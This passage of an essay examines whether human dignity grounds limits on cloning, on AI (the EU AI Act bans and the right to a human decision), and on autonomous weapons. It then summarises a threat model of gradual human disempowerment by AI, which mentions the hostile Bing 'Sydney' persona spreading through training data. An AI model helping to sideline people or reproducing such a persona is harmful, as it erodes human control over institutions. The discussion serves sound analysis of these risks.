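The Oviedo Convention is still the only binding international treaty on human rights in biomedicine, according to the Council of Europe's *Oviedo Convention and its Protocols*, and it still bans heritable editing. Elsewhere the limits are national. Britain never ratified the convention because it found the rules on embryo research too strict, and Germany didn't partly because it found the protections too weak. Both have their own restrictions, although since 2015 Britain has allowed doctors to replace a mother's faulty mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry a few genes. In 2015 the United States Congress began attaching a clause to the drug regulator's budget that stops it from considering trials of heritable editing, but the clause lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it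 had raised about $30 million to find out whether editing embryos could be made safe.

### Which bans held, and why

The ban on reproductive cloning has the best record. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced evidence, and nobody else has shown that one exists. It is hard to give dignity much of the credit, because the United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning and no cloned child is known to have been born there either. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, which would be an appalling success rate for human pregnancies. Most people also found the idea repulsive, and very few wanted a clone.

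Cloning would have to become safe before anyone could see what dignity adds to the case against it. A ban based on safety would then lapse, but the 1998 protocol would still apply because its drafters gave reasons that do not depend on medical risk. This has not been tested yet, and heritable editing will probably be the first test, since some parents want it and companies hope to sell it.

The precise definition of reproductive cloning probably helped governments ban it more than the principle of dignity did. Transferring a cloned embryo to a womb is a single identifiable act, usually done in a clinic that needs a licence, and a prosecutor can ask whether the embryo had the same nuclear genes as another person. Governments that disagreed about religion, moral philosophy and the status of embryos could all forbid it. The UN declaration also calls on states to prohibit genetic engineering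 techniques "that may be contrary to human dignity", but a laboratory could not tell from those words which techniques to stop using.

Gradual disempowerment has no comparable moment for lawmakers to respond to. Companies also risk losing customers to rivals if they don't adopt AI, a pressure that never existed for human cloning.

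## What do AI laws and codes forbid in the name of dignity?

Official texts on AI often mention dignity without forbidding anything. Rueda and colleagues point out that *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 United Nations report, lists dignity as a risk alongside manipulation, sentencing, surveillance and many others. The list doesn't identify which products companies should stop selling. The European Union's 2024 AI Act does contain bans, and officials justify several of them partly by dignity, though the word does not appear in the bans themselves.

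The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 bans a few practices, and the original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, are legal but must meet requirements such as data quality and human oversight. Most other systems face few rules or none.

Rueda and colleagues count six uses of "dignity" in the Act and no definition. Several are in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, which explain a law's purposes and help judges to interpret it but impose no duties:

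- **Recital 27** describes trustworthy AI as a tool that serves people and respects their dignity and autonomy.
- **Recital 28**, which the Commission reproduces in European Commission's *Recital 28*, explains that the banned practices contradict respect for human dignity, along with freedom, equality and other values of the Union.
- **Recital 31** warns that social scoring may violate the right to dignity.
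- **Recital 48** puts dignity first among the rights to consider when deciding which systems are high-risk.
- **Recital 58** warns that systems which decide on public benefits may infringe applicants' dignity.

The last of these describes Nora's situation almost exactly. The Act classes the system that refused her benefit as high-risk but does not forbid it. The requirements for such systems were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment published that July postponed them to December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

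### Three bans and their reasons

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) link dignity to particular bans most clearly. The guidelines are not binding, and only the European Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but national regulators are supposed to consult them.

| Banned practice | Where dignity comes in | What decides whether the ban applies |
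|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | The guidelines present the ban as a protection against AI that reduces people to "mere tools". | The system distorts someone's decision in a way likely to cause significant harm. |
| Social scoring | Both the preamble and the guidelines name dignity as a right at stake. | A score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. |
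| Reading emotions at work or in education | The guidelines name dignity, but the recital that explains the ban does not. | The system infers feelings from a face, a voice or other bodily data, and has no medical or safety purpose. |

The reason given for the first ban could have come from Kant, but it would justify a much broader ban. Suppose a shopping assistant tricks a customer into buying a ten-euro phone case by inventing a shortage. It uses her merely as a means, just as Kant's borrower used the lender. But a ten-euro loss is too small to count as significant harm, so Article 5 does not apply and she has to rely on ordinary consumer law. The guidelines also describe individual autonomy as an essential aspect of dignity, and replacing "dignity" with "autonomy" throughout the passage would change its meaning very little.

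The ban can also apply when nobody meant to manipulate anyone, since a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because they lead to better ratings. Regulators therefore do not need to show that software can hold an attitude such as contempt. They can look at the technique and its effects, and hold the company that sold or used the system responsible. A company may avoid responsibility if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken proper precautions.

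Dignity fits the ban on social scoring better. An authority that combines someone's debts, traffic offences and volunteering into one grade is judging them as a person, not just as a borrower, as a bank does when it looks at how they repaid earlier loans. Using that grade to decide who gets housing or a school place creates something like the ranks that Vlastos's single-caste society was supposed to have abolished. The European Commission applies the ban to private companies as well as governments. It counts singling people out for extra fraud inspections as unfavourable treatment, even if the inspectors find nothing and the people suffer no further harm. Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily make the practice legal if the AI system's score plays an important enough part in the decision.

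### A ban on undressing apps

In 2026 the EU added two bans to Article 5, one on "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude or sexual image, and one on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Neither was in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. Cuatrecasas traces them to the positions that member governments and the European Parliament adopted in March 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that when the negotiators reached a deal, Michael McNamara, who had led for one of Parliament's committees, welcomed the means to act against AI systems that "compromise fundamental rights or human dignity".

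The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the reasons for the bans. It lists the victims' dignity first among the rights at risk, followed by personal autonomy, integrity and private life. Because the bans restrict free expression and the freedom to run a business, lawmakers had to justify them by the rights they protect. They cited the dignity article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and seven other articles. They also argued that the restrictions were proportionate, whereas in the German aircraft case dignity could not be weighed against other interests.

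Three other conditions limit the first ban. According to the wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), it covers "realistic" material about an "identifiable" person who has not given explicit consent. The ban therefore does not cover a cartoon, however cruel, or an app that lets a customer try on underwear with her agreement. It does cover a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such pictures and its provider has not taken reasonable steps to stop them. The consent condition reflects dignity as empowerment, because the person in the picture decides. A law that followed the French judges in the dwarf-tossing case, who thought consent irrelevant, would not include that condition.

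Consent and privacy cannot explain the second ban when it covers wholly synthetic images that show no real child. The preamble calls such material a grave risk to human dignity, and dignity here sounds like the worth of humankind that German judges invoked against the laser game. But the preamble also says the material may normalise and increase sexual violence against children, which would probably have been enough to justify the ban on its own.

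Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, victims can complain to a regulator or go directly to court, and companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover. On the same day, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. It also published draft guidelines on the bans and is accepting comments on the draft until 8 January 2027.

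European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, does not dispute that the harm is real. But its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects that lawmakers rushed the bans and bypassed the Act's existing procedure for adding new ones. It also complains that companies may still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. That is a strange gap for a limit based on human dignity, since people outside the EU have the same dignity as people inside it.

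### Two international texts with few bans

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), unlike the AI Act, has a separate article on dignity. Article 7 requires states to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout an AI system's life. The explanatory report adds that AI should not dehumanise people, undermine their agency or reduce them to data points, and that nobody should make AI systems seem human in ways that interfere with dignity.

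The convention leaves governments a great deal of choice. One state could decide that a chatbot with a human name and a warm voice interferes with dignity, while another could use the same chatbot to answer tax questions, and the convention would allow both. Article 16 only requires each state to assess whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium, and states may choose how to deal with private companies. Britain, the United States and the EU signed on the first day, in September 2024, but signing alone does not bind them. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

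UNESCO's members adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It describes dignity as the intrinsic and equal worth of each individual, which is the first claim of McCrudden's minimum core. It also states that nobody should be objectified when interacting with AI, such as when a robot helps care for them. Its opposition to using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance comes closer to a real prohibition, but this appears under the principle of proportionality, not in the passage on dignity, and the recommendation is not legally binding.

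### What Leo XIV asks for

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of papal teaching) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the poverty of factory workers, and he thinks the present change may have even greater consequences.

The encyclical's best-known demand is that AI be "disarmed". In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) explained that he chose this strong word deliberately, to mean freeing AI from the thinking that makes it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared this to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. The comparison shows how serious he thinks the matter is, but it does not help much with drafting a rule. Inspectors can check nuclear disarmament by counting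 warheads, but counting AI models would not separate harmful uses from good ones, because the same model may help a hospital find tumours and help an insurer reject people who have them.

In its discussion of war, the encyclical rejects leaving "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to machines and calls for a chain of responsibility that others can identify and verify, according to PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*. It also calls for people to be able to appeal when a system excludes them, and for public debate about the values that developers give to AI.

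These demands rest on the belief that God gives people their dignity, but an atheist could accept every one of them. Darwall would ask for identifiable responsibility, Waldron would ask for the appeal, and a Kantian might want the debate so that people could see the rules as their own. The last demand also concerns something the EU's bans don't cover, because a model can comply with all of Article 5 while a handful of employees decide how it answers moral questions from millions of people. Leo cannot enforce any of these demands, and he told his audience that the Church does not have the technical answers.

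### Rules for Claude and ChatGPT

The people Leo XIV thanked at the presentation included Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's own document about values, its constitution for Claude, describes how the company wants the model to behave and is used in training. Anthropic published a much longer version in January 2026.

In the constitution, dignity supports one fairly definite rule. Claude should treat users with basic dignity and ignore a business's instructions to demean them in ways they would not want. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it talks about and give it another name and personality, but they may not turn it against its users. An airline could therefore tell Claude to discuss only flights, but not to mock passengers who ask for refunds. A user who asks Claude for harsh criticism of his poetry may still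 get it.

This rule is close to Rosen's idea of dignity as respectful treatment, and it does equally little about gradual disempowerment. It also reflects the idea of dignity as empowerment, because it depends on what the user wants.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which sets out how the models behind ChatGPT should behave. Editions from late 2025 begin with a few red lines, one of which forbids using the models to exclude or manipulate people on a large scale, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. This rule comes closer to addressing gradual disempowerment than anything in Article 5, and it names the harms directly, so it can be applied without first working out what dignity requires. But neither company's document gives outsiders much to enforce. The airline's passenger cannot sue to enforce Claude's constitution, and both companies can rewrite their rules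 whenever they like.

### Would the bans change without the word?

Rueda and twelve colleagues make the most direct attack on these uses of dignity, extending to AI the kind of complaint Macklin made about medicine. They object to undefined appeals to dignity for three reasons.

Dignity is used to support opposite conclusions. Writers have invoked it both to defend and to oppose robots that care for old people. Sex robots may respect the dignity of disabled people's sexual lives and also offend against the dignity of women. The word can also serve as a slogan that stirs strong feelings against a technology and ends the conversation before anyone has given a reason. It often stands in for a more exact concern, such as the risk of treating people as if they had no autonomy, or the loss of human company when machines take over care.

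The first complaint is weaker than the other two because people also cite freedom and equality on both sides of most arguments. The thirteen concede that this is true of ethical principles in general. The complaint about stand-ins is the most serious, and it can be checked against an actual law.

Defenders think the breadth of the word "dignity" is useful. In *"Oh, Dignity too?" Said the Robot* (2020), Lexo Zardiashvili and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga proposed dignity as the basis for governing robots and saw its flexibility as an advantage. Robots and AI systems will create problems that no existing rule addresses, and a broad principle that most countries already accept gives regulators a starting point. Sue Anne Teo, a human rights scholar, also defends the concept as useful in *Human Dignity and AI* (2023). This defence is strongest where AI affects people in ways that are poorly captured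 by separate, established rights such as privacy and free speech.

The ban on reading emotions at work is a good test, because the European Commission has explained its limits in detail. A call centre may not use software to detect anger in its employees' voices, but it may use the same software on its customers. The ban also protects job applicants. It covers software that infers anger from the rhythm of someone's typing, but not from the words typed, because words are not biometric data. A company may analyse its employees' emotions to train them, provided the results never reach the personnel department or affect their careers.

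The critics are right that dignity does not determine the scope of this ban. All of these distinctions would remain if the word "dignity" were deleted from the guidelines. A customer has as much dignity as the employee who answers the phone, so dignity cannot explain why the two are treated differently. But the employee, unlike the customer, cannot hang up. The Act's own explanation relies on that imbalance of power, along with the intrusion into people's lives, the risk of discrimination and the poor science behind the software.

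The word "dignity" may still matter in a borderline case, since a defender could argue that judges must read the Act in the light of fundamental rights, including dignity. But the guidelines make this less likely, because they advise regulators to interpret the bans narrowly given the high fines.

The defenders have a better argument about how long the ban will last. Suppose that in a few years software can read emotions accurately in people of any culture or skin colour. The objections about bad science and discrimination would then disappear, and employers would ask the EU to lift the ban. Privacy and the imbalance of power would still be reasons to keep it, and for most workers they would be enough. They would be weaker for an engineer with five job offers who is happy to wear a sensor for a large bonus. Lawmakers could still refuse her because a rule with no exceptions is easier to enforce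 and protects colleagues who could not risk saying no. To refuse her for her own sake, they would need dignity as constraint, and she could give them the answer Wackenheim gave the mayors.

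## Does dignity require that a human make certain decisions?

The EU's bans stop companies from doing certain things with AI, such as reading an employee's emotions. A right to a human decision instead entitles people to have a human, rather than a machine, decide matters that seriously affect them, even if the machine does nothing objectionable in reaching its answer. Versions of this right have been in European law for almost fifty years, and it is still the most concrete limit on AI that anyone has drawn from dignity.

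### From a French law to Article 22

In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identification number, in a project called SAFARI. After an outcry the government appointed a commission, and in January 1978 parliament passed a law on computing and civil liberties. Under its second article, courts could not use an automated profile of a person at all when making a decision that involved judging that person's behaviour. Public authorities and companies could use a profile for such decisions, but not as the only basis. The stricter rule for courts remains in French law today, in slightly different words.

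In 1995, a European Community directive extended the weaker rule to all member states. The European Commission had argued in its first proposal, in 1990, that if powerful institutions decide on the basis of someone's "data shadow" alone, that person can no longer influence how those institutions reach decisions. The Commission worried more about this loss of influence than about mistakes, so its explanation is closer to the concern about gradual disempowerment than most later arguments for the right are.

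The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards. Article 22 does not mention dignity, and it would not do well on the test of priority because its exceptions are so wide.

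The word "solely" also seemed to let companies avoid Article 22 by having somebody sign each decision. The European Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency called the details a trade secret and said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having decided anything, while the lender could not explain the score it had relied on. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which companies must obey whether or not anyone complains.

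Some national rules are more exact. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council let public authorities automate individual decisions, but not with algorithms that revise their own rules unless the authority checks and approves the changes. This partly answers the Kantian objection to rules that nobody can state. German tax offices may process a return without any official reading it, but if the taxpayer writes in a free-text field that something needs an official's attention, an official has to deal with it. The same rule would have been enough for Nora, whose remarks on the benefit form went unread.

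Governments have since begun to loosen the general right. A 2025 British law lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they tell people and let them object, comment and obtain human intervention. The limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the decision. Under both, a human mostly gets involved afterwards, on request. Darwall could accept that, because somebody still has to answer to a person who objects, but it is much less than the French legislators of 1978 wanted for defendants.

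### Bearing the moral weight

Anyone who wants more than a review has to explain what is wrong with a machine decision that is accurate, unbiased and open to appeal. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, attempts this. The argument has five steps:

1. Some decisions affect a person's fundamental interests, above all life and liberty, and whoever makes them already has a duty to that person. A judge has such a duty to a defendant, and a doctor to a patient.
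2. Respecting people's dignity includes what Darwall called recognition respect, which everyone owes to others simply because they are moral agents.
3. In decisions of this kind, recognition respect requires someone to bear the moral weight. That person must understand what the decision means for this particular life, endorse it as their own and communicate it.
4. Only a moral agent can do that. An AI system cannot, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.
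5. A machine decision therefore fails to respect the person, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

A second argument concerns the effect on people who hand decisions over to machines. Judges who must apply a harsh law to the defendant in front of them keep asking whether the law is a good one, and judges who merely relay a program's output have less occasion to ask. Susienka borrows a phrase from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies break down when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for how they live together. This argument covers more cases than the first because it applies even when a decision has no victim. But it depends on a prediction about what people will do once machines take over, whereas the first would hold even if nothing else changed.

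Susienka concludes only that there is a moral right to a human decision in at least some grave cases, and she leaves public debate to settle which. She would let a defendant choose an AI judge, for instance after bad experiences with biased human judges, so her view is a form of dignity as empowerment. She also accepts that a country might reasonably decide, all things considered, to use AI because the alternative is years of delay, though she would want it to admit what it was giving up. A right that delay can outweigh is a weak barrier on the test of priority.

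Most of the argument rests on the third step. Suppose a judge passes the correct sentence while thinking about something else. If this wrongs the defendant, then ordinary courts wrong people every day, and a right to a human judge will not prevent it. If it does not, the defendant was never entitled to the judge's inner attention, only to a correct sentence from somebody who can be held accountable for it. Susienka's best answer is probably that the distracted judge fails in a duty he could have met, while a machine could not have met it. That difference is real, but it supports only a right to a decent chance of recognition, not a right to recognition itself.

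A weaker supporting argument is Susienka's objection that AI systems judge people by their postcode or their parents' conduct. Susienka writes that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". But a surgeon who tells a patient that nine in ten survive an operation is also relying on other people's outcomes, and the patient would be foolish to ignore that figure. The objection applies well to crude risk scores, but less well to a current language model that has read a person's entire file, which some tribunals do not do.

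### A right to a good machine instead

Susienka names the legal scholar Aziz Huq among those who advocate a right to a human decision. But Huq's 2020 *Virginia Law Review* article, "A Right to a Human Decision," argues against a general right of this kind. Huq considers four reasons for such a right: human decisions are more accurate, they let people take part and hear reasons, they are better reasoned and more tailored to the individual, and machine decisions harm society at large. He finds that none of these holds in general. The reasoning of human officials is also hard to inspect, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that moved them. He thinks people should instead have "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that they can enforce in court.

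In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Among defendants given a 30 per cent chance of reoffending, for example, about 30 per cent should reoffend. Huq uses the term more broadly, for a system that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

The strongest evidence on his side comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges had to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. They estimated that an algorithm could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42 per cent with no increase in crime, because judges had been releasing many high-risk defendants and jailing low-risk ones. This was a simulation, and judges may care about things the data do not record. But if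 the estimate is even half correct, a right to a human decision would have kept many people in jail who could have been at home, and they may not feel that being judged by a human respected their dignity.

Huq's alternative still involves human choices, though. A tool might mark each defendant in two groups of a hundred as high or low risk. If 60 per cent of those marked high and 20 per cent of those marked low reoffend in both groups, the marks mean the same thing for everybody.

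| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked high risk | 50, of whom 30 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Marked low risk | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Do not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Do not reoffend, but marked high risk | 20 (33 per cent) | 8 (11 per cent) |

A harmless person in Group A is three times as likely to get the damaging mark as a harmless person in Group B. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can be calibrated and also make each kind of error at the same rate in both groups. This is part of the dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Critics found that it wrongly marked black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, and its owner defended it using a different measure of fairness. Susienka notes that much depends on which conception of fairness one applies.

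Whoever chooses between these measures affects thousands of defendants they will never meet. Dignity does not determine which measure to choose, but Waldron's and Darwall's accounts suggest that a legislature or another body answerable to those defendants should make the choice in public, rather than a supplier's engineers. This would also be a human decision, made once for everybody rather than case by case, and it is compatible with everything Huq proposes.

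### The official who only signs

The obvious compromise, in which the machine recommends and a human decides, often works badly. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a program that flagged mismatches between a diagnosis and a treatment. Cigna disputed the reporting. If the figure is right, the doctors did not respect any of the patients in Susienka's sense, even though they were qualified and made every decision themselves.

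In 2022, Ben Green examined forty-one policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Overseers tend to defer to the system or overrule it in the wrong cases. Their presence can also make a faulty system look acceptable.

Susienka recognizes the problem and quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned in a study for the Council of Europe that such overseers become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control. The objection counts against laws that ask only for a human somewhere in the process. It does not refute Susienka's argument, which demands much more than a signature.

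Judges can sometimes tell whether human review is real or token. In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their part little more than symbolic and applied Article 22 of the GDPR. European data protection authorities likewise expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result.

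A regulator can check how many minutes a reviewer spends on a case and how often she disagrees with the system, but not whether she felt how serious the decision was. A low rate of disagreement may only mean that the system is good. The law should therefore reserve few decisions for humans and give those humans time to make them. An agency can afford to have an official carefully review each case in which it intends to lock someone up or take away their child. If the law requires the same review for every loan and parking fine, reviewers will sign off on decisions without careful thought.

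### Do people feel less respected by machines?

In 2022 the philosopher Paul Formosa and colleagues tested this with short medical stories. Participants imagined a human or an AI giving them a diagnosis or deciding whether they would get scarce treatment, with a good or bad result. They felt more respected by the humans and found the AI dehumanising. They also felt more respected when the result was good. The decision-maker mattered more for diagnoses, and the result mattered more for scarce treatment.

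Sarah Bankins, Formosa and others ran a similar experiment on workers the same year, using decisions in six areas of personnel management. People again generally preferred human decision-makers and favourable outcomes, but on some measures they preferred a favourable decision from an AI to an unfavourable one from a human.

Good news makes people feel more respected, which makes it hard to identify violations of dignity from such surveys. A correct refusal disappoints people whether a human or a machine makes it. If feeling less respected meant that someone's dignity had been violated, an office could respect everyone's dignity by approving every application.

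Researchers have also tested what drives this preference. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people thought AI judges less fair than human ones. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could follow, and it seemed to stem more from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness than from concern for dignity. These findings support Waldron, who holds that a person's rank entitles her to a hearing, and Huq, who would simply improve the machines, but they give little support to Susienka.

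A larger study from 2025 suggests the opposite. In nine experiments with 6,282 participants, the psychologist Matan Rubin and colleagues gave people sympathetic, AI-written replies to their personal troubles. Participants who were led to believe that a human had written the replies rated them as more empathic and supportive. The wording was the same, so better writing would not have closed the gap. These participants were seeking comfort rather than a verdict, but their reaction is consistent with the idea that people value recognition partly for whom it comes from. It is also consistent with mere prejudice against machines, and no experiment of this design can distinguish between the two explanations.

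Such feelings cannot settle whether an institution has wronged anyone, as Margalit's account of humiliation implies. A prisoner who never learns that a program rejected his parole does not feel hurt by it, but on Susienka's account the prison service has still wronged him. Surveys are better evidence about manners. On Rosen's view, respect consists partly in following a society's codes, so if nearly everyone takes an automated letter about a cancer diagnosis as an insult, a hospital that sends one is being insulting.

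However, codes change, and people who grow up confiding in chatbots may not mind a machine's verdict. A right based on their feelings would then lapse at about the time machines were making most of the decisions.

### Death by algorithm

The stakes are highest in war, where killing by humans is also hard to call respectful. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, asked governments in 2013 to suspend work on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. He later argued that such weapons reduce people to "zeros and ones". In his view, they cannot consider whether there is an alternative to killing, and the victim has nobody whose humanity he could appeal to, however hopeless the appeal. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that automated systems must not decide to take a human life. He held that whoever kills must recognise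 the target as a human being, understand what the loss of a life means and have reflected on the reasons for taking it.

Few soldiers have ever met this standard. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference knows nothing about the people there, and those people cannot appeal to the crew either. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist, concluded in 2019 that autonomous weapons can be said to offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do so too. She advised campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. Rueda and colleagues similarly find it striking that the argument from dignity became so prominent when there are several other ethical reasons to oppose these weapons.

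Heyns's defenders can reply that an officer at least chose to shell a particular village on a particular morning, and that a court can ask her why. But a commander who releases an armed drone over a valley for an hour has also made a choice that a court can ask him about. The two differ in how much each knew about what the weapon would hit. A human decision is also not enough to satisfy dignity, since the German aircraft judgment ruled out shooting down the plane however carefully the minister deliberated.

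Diplomats have mostly worked on the narrower matter of what a commander must know and control. Under a UN convention on conventional weapons, a group of government experts known as the GGE on LAWS spent three years on a draft. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. It requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and lists ways to ensure it:

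- Commanders limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission without a human.
- Its users can switch it off in time, or it disables itself.

The purpose of these conditions is to comply with the laws of war, for instance by sparing civilians. The draft does not contain the word "dignity". This kind of control would satisfy neither Heyns nor Asaro, because a commander could meet every condition without knowing that any particular person was about to die.

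The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for more in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which proposes to ban any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The 1997 treaty against landmines defines an anti-personnel mine in nearly the same words, and a mine is a very simple machine that kills without anyone's decision. An army could still use autonomous weapons against tanks and missiles, but not against people. The ICRC's reasons are practical. It finds it hard to imagine real combat in which such a weapon would reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and it fears that police forces would acquire these weapons next. The ban would therefore give Heyns most of what he wanted without relying on his argument, which makes it hard to say what dignity adds. A defender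 of the dignity argument can reply that the practical reasons would weaken if a weapon could recognise surrender better than a frightened young soldier does, while Heyns's reasons would not.

The ICRC did not get the ban it wanted. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after some late deletions. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the following week's meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", though a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

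Those states hoped the convention's review conference in Geneva that November would produce a mandate to negotiate, and Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four others proposed one. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, whose rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). For now, a loan applicant in Germany has a firmer right to a human decision than a soldier targeted by an autonomous weapon.

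## Would gradual disempowerment violate human dignity?

A right to a human decision protects people one case at a time. A country could honour it perfectly, with a human judge at every trial, while its people lost their influence over almost everything else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how this could happen even without a sudden jump in what AI can do.

### How institutions could stop needing people

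Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but more because these institutions cannot run without people. For over a century, about 60 per cent of America's GDP has gone to pay for labour. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work. This arrangement can work well for the customers even if nobody cares about them.

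States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that depends on educated workers and willing recruits has good reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Culture depends on people's attention, because a recipe or a religion spreads only if people take it up and pass it on. Beliefs that ruin the community that holds them have usually died out with it.

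Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI becomes better at nearly all mental work, people will have little other work to move to. Competition then pushes companies and governments to replace people, because a company that insists on human managers loses business to a faster rival, and a government that insists on human officers fears losing a war. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves fewer skilled people to hire and gives employers another reason to automate.

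Culture could change in a similar way once AI systems produce and pass on much of it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out the same character in other companies' systems. Sydney did little damage, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as an early example of a pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

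Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another may only move the problem. For instance, if AI takes people's wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then rely on the government to pay their rent, and a government funded by AI companies would no longer need them to be productive. The companies could also spend their new wealth on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and favorable laws would make them richer still. If the state tries to protect culture by regulating what AI systems may say, it gains power over what voters hear. Losses in the economy, the state and culture therefore reinforce one another. Making each AI system do exactly what its owner wants would not stop this, because the owners are themselves under competitive pressure.

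Gradual disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

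Nobody needs a theory of dignity to object to starvation or extinction. Relative disempowerment is the better test of whether dignity adds anything.

### Would people let it happen?

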